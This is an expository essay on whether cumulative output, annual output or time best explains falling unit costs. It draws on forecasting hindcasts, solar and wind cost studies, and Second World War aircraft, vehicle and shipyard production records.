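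An analyst who studies a single plant can still mistake the effects of other causes for learning. The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War, became a standard example of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used newly available records from Calship, one of the largest yards. The rise in output per worker there was strongly associated with more capital per worker and lower quality, which Thompson measured by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures.

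If a regression leaves out new equipment, its estimate of how much the yard learned from building earlier ships will include the hours that the equipment saved. The estimate will also include hours saved by poorer work. Neither saving is exogenous progress, since somebody had to buy the equipment and the yard had to keep launching weaker ships. Hours per ship can therefore fall for reasons other than cumulative output or the passage of time.

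*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson 2012) later extended this doubt to the subject as a whole. It called the fall in unit cost with cumulative output one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but argued that direct evidence did not sufficiently support reinterpreting it as organizational learning. That evidence has to come from records of what changed inside a factory, or from periods when output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did during the war.

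## Which variable forecasts cost best

Analysts can compare cumulative output, annual output and time as predictors of cost without studying what happens inside a factory. They fit a formula based on each variable to data up to some past year, use it to predict the costs that followed, and measure the errors. This method, called hindcasting, is a harder test than checking how well a formula fits the data, because merely tracing the ups and downs of old data doesn't improve a formula's predictions.

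Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for predicting the logarithm of unit cost by hindcasting the costs of 62 products, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies. They used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both output and inflation-adjusted cost or price. The longest covered 39 years.

| Formula | Predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|
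| Wright | Cumulative output | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative output up to the previous year | About as good as Wright |
| Moore | Calendar year | Close to Wright, somewhat worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual output | Significantly worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual output, and cumulative output up to the previous year | Errors grew significantly faster than Wright's |
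| Nordhaus | Calendar year and cumulative output | Good fit to the past, erratic forecasts; dropped |

The formulas use the logarithms of the output variables but leave the year untransformed. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. As a forecasting formula for any product, it needs only past costs and their dates.

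For each product, Nagy and colleagues treated one past year as the present, fitted each formula by least squares to the earlier data, and predicted the cost in every later year. They then repeated this with other years as the present. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted cost, so predicting double the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it.

The comparison produced 37,745 forecast errors, excluding those from the Nordhaus formula, but far fewer independent tests, because a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1990 will usually miss in the same direction. Long series also count for more, since a 39-year series yields several hundred pairs of forecast and target years and a 10-year series only a few dozen. The comparison at long horizons therefore depends heavily on a few products, including aluminum, magnesium, transistors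 and DRAMs.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the forecast errors. They found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows roughly linearly with the number of years ahead. The model gives each formula its own line, adjusts the line's height and slope for each product, and allows errors from neighboring years to be correlated.

### A narrow win for Wright

The lines for the five remaining formulas start between 0.16 and 0.19 and rise by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. The paper's summary figure of 2.5% a year is easy to misread because it refers to the square root of a logarithm. In terms of cost, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, about 50% after ten, and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

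The choice of formula makes little difference to these numbers. With a starting level in the middle of the range, the flattest slope gives a typical error of a factor of 2.7 after twenty years, and the steepest gives 3.5. Differences between products are about ten times as large as those between formulas, so a planner can judge the likely error better from the product than from the formula. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

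Wright's law forecast costs best. Its errors grew more slowly than those of Moore's law, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues expected the gap to widen over longer periods, because their earlier work had found that information technologies improve faster than exponentially over many decades, while Moore's law assumes a constant yearly percentage improvement.

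Nordhaus's own estimates for the American business sector help explain why his formula fails. They combine a learning gain of about 8% a year with a time trend of about −7%, and the formula fits sixty years of history well. But if output growth slows modestly, from 3.8% to 2%, the learning term adds only about 4%, and the formula gives the absurd forecast that productivity will fall by almost 3% a year.

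### What Goddard's result shows

Goddard's formula had a significantly higher starting error than each of the others, though its errors grew no faster than Wright's. Nagy and colleagues inferred that cumulative output contains information that annual output lacks, which they thought suggested a learning effect in addition to economies of scale. They also thought economies of scale were important, because Goddard's formula did not do much worse.

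The inference about learning is weaker than it looks, because Moore's law, which uses time rather than production experience, also beat Goddard's formula at short horizons. Time and cumulative output both move smoothly, while annual output fluctuates. If a recession cuts a year's output by 20%, an 80% opportunity curve predicts that unit cost will rise by about 7%, even though the factory still has its machines and methods. Such errors matter most at short horizons, before the long-run trend outweighs them.

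Averaging output over the last several years might have removed much of this handicap and would fit Goddard's explanation better, but Nagy and colleagues did not test such an average. Annual output also rarely fell much in their data, so they tested Goddard's view mainly under conditions where it predicts almost the same costs as Wright's law.

### Output has to be forecast too

Wright's and Goddard's formulas predict the cost at a given level of output, not in a given year. In the hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues supplied the output that producers actually achieved, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Moore's law came close to Wright's in accuracy without using this information, so its performance is arguably more impressive.

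Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative output to grow by 15% a year, but it grows by 30%. After ten years it will be 3.4 times as large as expected. Even if the 80% curve holds exactly, the actual cost will be a third below the forecast.

Energy forecasters have made this kind of mistake. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, observes that they have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to replacing fossil fuels. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, examined about 570 scenarios from models climate researchers use and found several that assume less solar capacity in 2040 than operates today.

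A forecaster who uses Moore's law to extend the yearly trend in cost is assuming, without saying so, that output doesn't affect cost or that it will keep growing as before. With Wright's law, a government can at least estimate how the cost of solar panels would change if it bought twice as many, provided that output does lower cost.

### The solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues also fitted Moore's law to the cost of electricity from residential solar systems between 1977 and 2009. Their central forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error and isn't a confidence interval, so a result somewhat outside it would not be very surprising.

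Residential solar power in the United States actually cost about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour without subsidies in early 2020. This figure is calculated from reported progress toward a federal target of 10 cents. The Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) put the 2017 cost at 16 cents, and TaiyangNews' *SunShot Initiative Achieves 6 ct/kWh Goal* put progress toward the target that year at 86%. These figures imply a starting cost of about 53 cents. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* (2021) reports that residential systems had come 93% of the way to the target in early 2020, which gives a cost of about 13 cents.

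The actual cost was more than twice the central forecast and slightly above the top of the range. Inflation may explain part of the gap, because Nagy and colleagues did not state which year's dollars they used. If the forecast is in 2009 dollars, the equivalent of 13 cents in 2020 is about 11 cents, which is just inside the range.

Nagy and colleagues' forecast of 6 cents in 2020 was for electricity from residential solar systems. They wrote that electricity from industrial-scale systems typically costs two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents for large plants in 2020. Large plants had reached 6 cents by 2017, but this doesn't mean the forecast was met three years early.

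The forecast was too low mainly because it started from too low a cost, not because it assumed too fast a decline. Nagy and colleagues expected the cost to fall from 6 cents in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030, or roughly 10% a year. If the 53 cents refers to 2010, when the government set its target, the actual cost fell by about 13% a year over the next decade. Solar costs had recently risen above their long-run trend, but the method forecasts from the fitted line, so the projected cost dropped sharply in the first year. Applying the same yearly percentage to the last observed cost would have given a higher forecast. The forecast and the government's figures may also assume different amounts of sunshine or interest rates.

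### Why the two laws nearly tie

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, recast Moore's law so that a forecast begins at the latest cost. Each year's cost equals the previous year's, reduced by a constant percentage and then disturbed by a random shock. The shocks stay in the cost permanently, so a forecaster has no reason to expect it to return to an old trend line. In the simplest version, where each year's shock is independent of the last,

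expected squared error = s² × (T + T²/n)

where s is the typical size of a yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The errors are again logarithmic. The first term, T, comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second, T²/n, comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because a mistake about the yearly percentage repeats itself every year.

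When shocks are 10% and a forecast uses five past changes, the typical error is about 12% one year ahead but a factor of 1.7 ten years ahead. Using twenty past changes reduces the ten-year error to a factor of 1.5. More data cannot reduce it much further, because most of the remaining error comes from future shocks.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* derives the matching formula for Wright's law, assuming that the forecaster knows future output:

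expected squared error = s² × (T + f × T²/n)

The factor f is the square of future growth in cumulative output, divided by the sum of the square of average past growth and the variance of past growth. If cumulative output grows at the same constant rate in the past and future, f equals 1 and the two formulas are identical. Erratic past growth makes f smaller, because observing how cost responds to both fast and slow growth improves the estimate of the learning exponent.

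In practice f is often close to 1. Cumulative output of ethylene grew by 11.4% a year on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. If future growth matches the past average, f is 0.998. So even if Wright's law were exactly true for ethylene and the forecaster knew future output, using the law would improve the forecast by too little to detect. For solar modules f is about 0.85, and for wind turbines, whose growth was far more erratic, it is about 0.53.

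The factor is often so close to 1 because a running total smooths out swings in annual output. If annual output grows by an average of 10% a year, with random variation, the growth of cumulative output varies only about 22% as much. Even at 30% average growth, it varies only 39% as much.

The researchers tested both laws on 51 products, using only six years of data for each forecast and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate overall. It seemed to do a little better at the longest horizons, but the researchers put little weight on this because they had few forecasts that far ahead.

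They also generated artificial data that obeyed Wright's law and found that the real forecast errors looked like the artificial ones. This result is consistent with the law, but it is not evidence against the possibility that output has no effect on cost, which the researchers said they had not tested.

The choice of products probably makes a tie more likely as well. Most of the series came from published experience curves, and the researchers kept only products whose costs had clearly improved. They also dropped electric ranges because annual output had not grown, and their method for estimating earlier production requires growth. A product with falling costs and flat output could help distinguish the two laws.

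Other studies have found one variable clearly better, but they disagree on which. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* cites Alberth, who concluded in 2008 that experience curves were vastly superior to a time trend. It also cites 2016 work by Magee and colleagues, who found that costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts, even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. However, patents are a poor measure of production experience, so this finding is better evidence about research effort than about Wright's law.

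### Solar costs country by country

Solar power grew at different times and speeds in different countries, so comparing countries might help solve the problem. Baumgärtner and Farmer tried this with the balance-of-system cost, which covers everything in a solar installation except the panels, such as wiring, labor and permits. Panels trade on a world market, but local firms do much of the remaining work, so a country's own experience might lower this cost.

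They compared four models, using five years of data at a time to forecast the years that followed.

| Model | What lowers a country's cost | Rate of decline | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, global | Total solar capacity built worldwide | Same for all countries | Tied |
| Wright, local | Total capacity built in that country | Same for all countries | Tied |
| Moore, local | Time | Same for all countries | Tied |
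| Wright, local, separate exponents | Total capacity built in that country | Different for each country | Worst |

The model with a separate learning exponent for each country is the least accurate, although it looks the most realistic because countries may well learn at different rates. Five noisy observations are too few to estimate a country's own exponent reliably, so a shared estimate is more accurate even if it is slightly wrong for every country. With longer series, separate exponents might become as accurate.

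The tie among the other models is also unsurprising, because installed capacity grew roughly exponentially in most countries and national totals rose along with the world total. The countries' costs also moved together so closely that 42 national series contained only about as much information as five independent ones.

Baumgärtner and Farmer preferred the global Wright model because national costs converged and because it gave narrower, better-calibrated uncertainty ranges, not because of the accuracy of its central forecasts. National costs should drift apart if each country learns only from its own installations or follows its own random path. Their convergence is good evidence that knowledge or equipment spreads between countries. We can't tell from these results whether output or time lowers costs, because the comparison did not include a global Moore model.

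The choice of law changes the forecast cost of solar electricity in 2050. Extending the yearly trend gives about $8 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth also slows the fall in cost, and plausible scenarios give $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and they call the choice of method an open question.

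Neither law works for the cost of installing wind turbines. Turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the average installation cost did not fall over almost three decades, although capacity grew enormously. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which offsets what installers learn. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. As Asher argued for airframes, the total-cost curve flattens because some components of the cost fall more slowly than others.

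### Production rates in aircraft estimates

Defense analysts have long debated whether to put annual output into the learning curve alongside cumulative output. The usual formula, which RAND researchers introduced in 1974, is

unit cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b) × (production rate)^(−c)

where the rate is the number of aircraft in a year or a production lot. Its inventors tried it on 29 aircraft and found it too unreliable for general use, because the effect depended on why the rate had changed. Later studies disagreed, often on the basis of small samples.

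In *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues assembled the largest sample so far, 540 lots from 68 US Air Force programs. They fitted each program's costs twice, with and without the production rate. Adding the rate reduced a program's median percentage error by 10% on average (95% confidence interval 1% to 19%).

The reduction is a tenth of the error, not of the cost. In one program the median error fell from 4.0% to 3.1% of unit cost, an unusually large improvement. A typical error of 2% would fall to 1.8%, bringing the estimate for a $100 million aircraft $200,000 closer to the actual cost. Ahern and colleagues write that a 10% deviation often means millions of dollars per aircraft, but that would require a 10% change in the cost itself.

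The improvement may also be largely an artifact, because Ahern and colleagues measured errors on the same lots they had used to fit the curves, and an extra variable almost always improves such a fit. The programs averaged about eight lots each. With eight lots, adding an irrelevant variable to a two-parameter regression reduces the typical error by about 9%. With four, the minimum they accepted, the reduction is about 29%. An average improvement of 10% is therefore no more than we would expect from chance. Their significance test compares the improvement with zero, so an irrelevant variable could also pass it.

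A hindcast would be more convincing. In the closest one available, Nagy and colleagues tested the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula, which also combines annual and cumulative output. Its errors grew faster than those of Wright's law alone, and they blamed the extra parameter.

A production-rate term may still be useful for military aircraft. The contractor has large fixed costs, and the analyst often knows the next lot's size because the government decides how many aircraft to buy each year. Ahern and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Moses, who found that the rate helped most when fixed costs were large, when production was growing, or when lot sizes varied widely.

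## What happened to cost when output stopped growing

The competing explanations are easiest to tell apart when output falls. Wright's law still predicts a lower unit cost, Goddard's formula predicts a higher one, and a pure time trend predicts that cost will keep falling at the same yearly rate. American arms production in the Second World War is the best source of such cases, because it grew enormously, leveled off in 1943 and 1944, and shrank in 1945, and the manufacturers kept unusually detailed records.

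### Why war orders are useful evidence

War orders largely avoid reverse causality, because an army that needs tanks buys them at almost any price. As evidence, Lafond and colleagues cite the government's rules for placing contracts, which in 1940 listed price as one of twelve criteria. By March 1942 the government had dropped price and kept only three: speed of delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

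Military need explains how many airplanes the government bought better than it explains which factories got the orders, since officials could favor plants that were improving quickly. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found signs of this in monthly records from wartime aircraft plants, where production lines with more cumulative output than others had already been more productive during the preceding year. Part of the usual learning curve for these plants is therefore probably due to reverse causality.

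The war also reduced the collinearity between time, monthly output and cumulative output. Their correlations range from about 0.47 to 0.86 in Lafond and colleagues' data, while those in Lieberman's chemical data were all above 0.9. Some of the wartime correlations are still high, but the labor records alone contain about 3,000 monthly observations, enough for usable estimates.

### Splitting the decline between experience and time

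Lafond and colleagues assembled records of labor, unit costs and contract prices. The labor series cover 124 combinations of aircraft and plant, 5 types of ship, and 23 products, mostly vehicles, from Ford's archive. The unit costs come from a formerly classified munitions handbook that gives an early and a late wartime cost for each product. The contract prices are monthly indexes for branches of the War Department.

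| Records | Measure | Average fall per month | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 labor series | Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| 523 munitions products | Total unit cost | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| 7 procurement branches | Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Where they had monthly data, they fitted an equation for the change from one month to the next:

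change in log(cost) = −m − b × change in log(cumulative output) − c × change in log(monthly output)

Here m is a fixed monthly decline, b is the learning exponent, and c measures economies of scale. Suppose two plants each build 100 airplanes this month. The first had already built 1,000, so its cumulative output grows by 10%. The second had built 5,000, so its cumulative output grows by 2%. With the estimates from the labor records (m = 2.2% and b = 0.217), hours fall by about 4.3% at the first plant and 2.6% at the second. The time trend accounts for 2.2 percentage points of the decline at each plant, and cumulative output accounts for the rest.

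Cumulative output in the labor records grew by about 20% a month on average, so it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall in hours. In the other two sets it accounts for somewhat less than half. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The estimated effect of monthly output was close to zero in all three sets.

The even split is less certain than the table suggests. A trend of 2.2% a month means costs fell about 23% a year, which is faster than ordinary technological progress. The trend probably includes the effects of new machinery, better supplies of parts and other wartime improvements at many plants at once. These gains don't depend on one product's cumulative output, but most of them would not have happened without the war.

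A regression may also attribute to cumulative output improvements that came with a plant's age. At any plant with constant output, cumulative output grows by 100% in the second month, 50% in the third and 10% in the eleventh, whether the plant builds ten airplanes a month or a hundred. If engineers need half a year to fix a new factory's start-up problems, however much it produces, the fast early improvement will look like learning from output. The regression can separate the effects of age and output only if it includes plants whose output followed different paths.

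The results also change with the method. Regressing the level of labor hours on the level of cumulative output, instead of comparing monthly changes, lowers the time trend to about 0.4% a month. Using the previous month's cumulative output instead of the current month's raises the trend to 3.6%, more than half of the total decline. When each procurement branch gets its own time trend, the effect of cumulative output on contract prices disappears, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The safest conclusion is that neither experience nor time accounts for the whole decline in costs.

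When Lafond and colleagues analyzed 118 of the labor series separately, the learning exponents also varied widely by product, from below zero to about 1. Prices of Quartermaster goods, such as clothing, rose during the war. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend stimulating demand only for products whose costs have responded to experience.

### Counting what came before the war

Cumulative output should include units made before the war, but for most products nobody knows the number. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by comparing each category's earlier production with its wartime production, because the usual assumption of steady earlier growth makes little sense for weapons. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 60,000 airplanes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they gave every aircraft model earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime total. For example, they credited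 the P-61 Black Widow, a night fighter with 680 units built, with 136 earlier units.

This correction strongly affects the slope. Earlier output of trucks was about twice wartime output, so wartime production added only 0.6 of a doubling to cumulative output, compared with 2.6 doublings for aircraft. If trucks and aircraft both became 10% cheaper and experience was the only cause, the learning rate would be 16% for trucks and 4% for aircraft.

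In *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) explain that they left the labor series uncorrected because the rule would give late-starting plants little earlier experience. Those plants built few airplanes but had the most to copy from others. They also tried much larger and smaller corrections for all three sets, and judge that no plausible change would raise the time trend's share above about 70%.

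### The armored car that kept getting cheaper

Ford began building the M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached about 400 a month in September. Output dropped steeply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. Labor hours per car still kept falling, and roughly halved over the whole run. They form a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic axes.

Goddard's formula predicts that hours would rise after September 1943, so the M-20 is good evidence against it. The M-20 is weaker evidence for Wright's law, because time was passing while cumulative output grew. The M-20 also shared its chassis with the M-8 armored car. Ford built 8,524 M-8s and 3,773 M-20s in nearly the same months, so its output of the common parts may have fallen less than its output of M-20s.

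### The bomber plant where hours rose again

At Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, by contrast, labor hours per B-17 rose when the company cut production. The five bombers delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labor hours per airframe. Output peaked at 362 bombers in March 1944, and hours per airframe reached a low of 15,316 in August. Boeing was by then converting the plant to the newer B-29. The 100 B-17s it delivered in December took an average of 21,357 hours each, 39% more than in August.

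Mishina fitted an ordinary learning curve to this history and found that hours fell by 28% per doubling of cumulative output, with an R² of 0.92. Despite the close overall fit, the curve's errors are systematic throughout 1944. It also can't produce a rise in hours, because cumulative output never falls. A time trend has the same problem.

Mishina then used an Army study of the plant, based on interviews with Boeing's staff, to find out why hours had fallen so far. He rejected economies of scale because the factory had stopped growing. Boeing had equipped it to build 75 bombers a month, and 96% of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942. The number of direct workers peaked at 21,083 in February 1942 and then fluctuated around 17,000. Yet the plant eventually built nearly five times as many bombers a month as planned. In Mishina's view, the plant's growing efficiency made the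 high output possible, rather than the reverse. Batches also grew from 100 airframes to 200, but they grew in steps, while hours declined smoothly.

Boeing also had little outside experience to draw on. It had built only about 2,100 airplanes in its first 25 years, most of them smaller or not made of metal. When Douglas and Vega began making B-17s under license, they learned from Boeing in Seattle.

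The design did not become simpler either. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the mass-produced versions, mostly because crews in combat had asked for them, and the added guns made the airplane harder to build. Army inspectors checked the bombers before accepting them, and the B-17 became known for bringing its crews home after heavy damage. Falling quality is therefore an unlikely explanation.

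Mishina also doubted that the workers had become more skilled. Many of the original craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing had to take whatever labor it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and about 16,000 by early 1944. So the plant did its best work with people who had only a year or two of factory experience. This is the least complete of his arguments, because a year may be long enough to master one narrow job. But it does show that the plant's progress over three years can't have come from the same people practicing the same tasks.

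Ross Thomson, an economic historian who commented on Mishina's chapter, accepted most of this for the period after mid-1942. Before then, output per labor hour had grown by about 14% a month, compared with 4% afterward. Thomson thought new equipment and economies of scale explained much of the early growth. If so, Goddard's account fits early B-17 production fairly well.

### Learning by stretching

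Mishina's own explanation starts with the lack of floor space. The number of airplanes in progress equals monthly output multiplied by the number of months each airplane spends in the plant. That time averaged 1.48 months in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. At 362 bombers a month, the plant would have needed room for about 536 airplanes at the 1942 pace, compared with about 174 at the 1944 pace.

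Boeing could produce more only by moving each bomber through the building faster. It reduced the number of parts that did not fit, and it divided the airframe into more subassemblies so that more people could work on it without getting in one another's way. Workers spent less time waiting and redoing earlier work. Mishina calls this "learning by stretching" and thinks managers did most of the learning.

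The production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes people working on the B-29. Because this staff's time does not count as direct labor, the fall in direct hours somewhat overstates the saving in all labor.

To test the idea, Mishina measured experience by the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. His preferred equation is

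labor hours = constant × (capital per labor hour)^(−0.74) × (monthly output)^(−0.27) × (highest monthly output so far)^(−0.52)

When building 100 bombers a month, a plant that had once built 362 a month would need only about half as many hours per bomber as a plant that had never built more than 100. When cumulative output was added to the model, its exponent was only 0.05 and not distinguishable from zero.

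If Mishina is right, Wright's law is wrong to tie cost to cumulative output, because a plant doesn't improve by running another month at a pace it has already reached. Goddard's formula also fails, because it predicts the same cost at 100 planes a month before and after the peak. But Goddard's underlying idea, that growth brings improvements, fits the evidence better. At Boeing after 1942, growth led to better coordination instead of more machines, and the plant kept much of the improvement when output fell.

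These explanations are hard to separate with the data, however, because during the 31 months of expansion, monthly output had a correlation of 0.97 with cumulative output and 0.996 with the highest output so far. The choice between them rests on the nine months of cutback, when Boeing was also converting the plant. Mishina concedes that the confusion could have hidden continued learning. Thomson adds that a new output record may result from earlier learning rather than cause learning.

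The timing raises another doubt. In August 1944, the plant delivered about 260 bombers, 28% fewer than in March. With capital per labor hour unchanged, Mishina's equation implies that hours should have been about 9% higher than in March, but they fell to their lowest level. For five months after output peaked, the B-17 plant behaved much like Ford's M-20 line, and hours rose only as the cutback deepened.

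### Following a change in demand for a year

Ilzetzki looked for changes in orders that had nothing to do with a plant's own productivity. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers on a mission against Schweinfurt, beyond the range of fighter escorts. Commanders concluded that bombers needed protection all the way, which increased demand for fighters regardless of how efficient their factories were. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft on all other lines.

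When demand for a line's aircraft rose by 1%, its output per labor hour rose by about a third of 1% within a year. If the same relation held for large changes, doubling demand would cut labor hours per aircraft by about 21%. This is close to the 80% curve, but with current output in place of cumulative output. The gains were 60 to 100% larger in plants that had used their equipment intensively early in the war, which fits Mishina's account of a plant stretched beyond its planned capacity.

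Ilzetzki also tested current and cumulative output together, and the effect of cumulative output faded very quickly. This is probably the best wartime evidence for Goddard. But Ilzetzki warns against treating it as a rejection of learning, because the method predicts current demand better than it predicts cumulative demand. The regressions also control for the previous six months of output, which removes part of each plant's experience from the comparison.

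Lafond and colleagues found almost no effect of monthly output in a data set dominated by wartime aircraft, and timing may explain why their result differs from Ilzetzki's. They related hours to output in the same month, while Ilzetzki followed each plant for a year. A plant that receives a large order in January may need until the fall to rearrange its production lines. Goddard wrote about annual output and the investment that growth makes possible. The near-zero monthly effect rules out quick savings from a busy month, but it is little evidence for or against this slower process.

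### Machines in the Liberty shipyards

Evidence from the Liberty shipyards once seemed to point clearly to cumulative output, rather than elapsed time, as the explanation for rising productivity. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping related the yards' production to their labor, capital, cumulative output and elapsed time. Mishina recounts that the effect of time became insignificant once Rapping included cumulative output. If productivity had simply risen with time, the result would have been the opposite.

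Rapping's conclusion depended on how well he had measured capital. In the 2001 version of the Liberty ship study, Thompson found that better records of the yards' investment changed the estimated learning rate. Lafond and colleagues read Thompson's study as showing that Rapping had greatly overestimated learning and that more capital explained most of the improvement.

Leaving out equipment can greatly overstate the learning rate. Suppose hours per ship fall by 49% over three doublings of cumulative output, which looks like an 80% curve. If new cranes and welding equipment would have cut hours by 30% without any learning, learning only has to explain a further 27% fall from that lower level. That is a 90% curve over three doublings, so half of the apparent learning rate comes from the equipment.

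Thompson's result supports Goddard's account more than Wright's, since Goddard expected growing output to lower costs through investment. But it does not show that current output was the cause. The yards presumably bought the equipment because they expected to build many ships, and expected output differs from both past and current output. By contrast, hours at Boeing's bomber plant kept falling long after most of its investment was complete.

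### Experience that wears off

Costs might also rise after a cutback because a firm forgets what it has learned. Benkard tested this in *Learning and Forgetting* with data on Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-body airliner whose output fell sharply in the mid-1970s. The data did not fit the prediction that unit cost must fall as cumulative output grows, and fit better if the savings from past production fade over time. Benkard also found that only part of the experience gained on one version of the aircraft carried over to the next.

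A learning curve with forgetting replaces cumulative output with a total that shrinks a little each month:

experience = (1 − d) × last month's experience + this month's output

where d is the share lost in a month. If d is zero, this is ordinary cumulative output. Ilzetzki gives Benkard's estimate as 5% a month, at which about 54% of the experience from any one airplane remains after a year.

Forgetting makes the results of Wright's law and Goddard's formula more similar. If a plant loses 5% of its experience each month and its output is constant, its experience stops growing when it equals 20 months of output, because the plant then forgets as much each month as it learns. Cost stops falling too, and depends only on how much the plant makes per month, as in Goddard's formula. If output then halves, unit cost on an 80% curve rises by about 9% within a year and by 25% in the long run. Even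 without buying machines, a new plant can therefore follow Wright's law for its first year or two and something like Goddard's formula later.

How fast organizations forget is uncertain. Mishina cites a 1990 study of the Liberty shipyards by Argote, Beckman and Epple, who estimated that only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge survived a year. At that rate, a yard would lose about 25% of its knowledge a month, and its experience would amount to little more than the last few months of production. Mishina questioned who could have known so much and forgotten it so fast, especially since labor turnover had little to do with the estimated loss.

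Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records and estimated much lower rates of forgetting, which may well be zero. The records let him control for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a different vessel may need more hours for a while, and in a regression that ignores the switch, those extra hours can look like forgetting.

Lafond and colleagues also allowed experience to decay. A loss of about 9% a month fit their labor records best, but only slightly better than no loss. Including this loss raised the time trend's share of the decline from 33% to 46%.

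Forgetting at Lockheed's rate is too slow to explain the 39% rise in hours at Boeing's Seattle plant. Even if the plant had learned nothing from the bombers it built after August 1944, losing 5% of its experience a month would have left it with 81% by December. On Mishina's simple learning curve, that loss would have raised hours by only about 10%. Disruption from the B-29 conversion and the difficulty of running a large plant at low volume are more likely causes.

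### Why the studies disagree

Lafond and colleagues write that Mishina's result for the B-17 does not generalize in their data. The Seattle plant is one of their aircraft series, so the two findings don't contradict each other. An average over 152 series can show a clear effect of cumulative output even if hours rose at some plants during the cutback. The average is the better guide when we know nothing else about a product, but a plant's own history is more useful to someone about to cut its production.

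The cutbacks also differed. Ford made fewer M-20s while still building a closely related vehicle, Boeing gave up its floor space to a new bomber, and Lockheed lost orders over several years. Neither Wright's law nor Goddard's formula accounts for these differences, but a firm that keeps its workers together and its line intact is more likely to retain what it has learned than one that moves both to another product.

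Wartime contracts may also have affected how fast costs fell. The government could renegotiate most of them after seeing a firm's actual costs, so a manufacturer kept little of what it saved. In peacetime a firm has more to gain from cutting costs, but it usually has spare capacity and is under less pressure to find faster methods. The Army also bought large numbers of aircraft with fairly fixed designs and sent many of them to separate centers for modification. Few peacetime manufacturers can keep a product that stable, so the wartime records probably show learning under better conditions than most factories have.

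## What cumulative output stands for inside the factory

Costs fall through changes such as redesigning a part, rearranging a work station, buying a bigger furnace or copying a competitor. Cumulative output doesn't lower costs by itself, so Wright's law holds only to the extent that cumulative output tracks these changes.

Practice on old equipment can raise productivity. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, the Horndal steelworks in Sweden received no investment beyond minor repairs and replacements. Its output per worker still rose by about 2% a year, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, so labor per ton fell by about 26% over the period. The average wartime production line in Lafond and colleagues' records achieved the same percentage reduction in labor per unit in under five months.

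Horndal became a standard example of learning by doing, but it doesn't fit Wright's law particularly well. If the works had already run for 30 years at a constant rate, another 15 years would have added only 0.6 of a doubling to its cumulative output, and an 80% curve would have cut labor per unit by 12%. Either Horndal's workers learned unusually fast for a mature plant, or some of the improvement came with time rather than output.

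### Research that follows expected sales

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. They used the company's cost and research records and accounts from its staff to explain why some costs fell faster than others. Cost followed production experience most closely for chemicals targeted by specific projects, especially research into cheaper ways of making them. Production experience generally did not prompt or guide this research.

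Cumulative output still predicted cost because it was related to the sales the company expected. A $300,000 project that saves 10 cents a pound pays for itself only after 3 million pounds. A company that has sold a million pounds a year for a decade can expect to recover the money in three years, while one that sells 50,000 pounds a year would need sixty. If managers choose projects this way, the chemicals with the largest cumulative output will get most of the research, and a chart will show their costs falling with experience.

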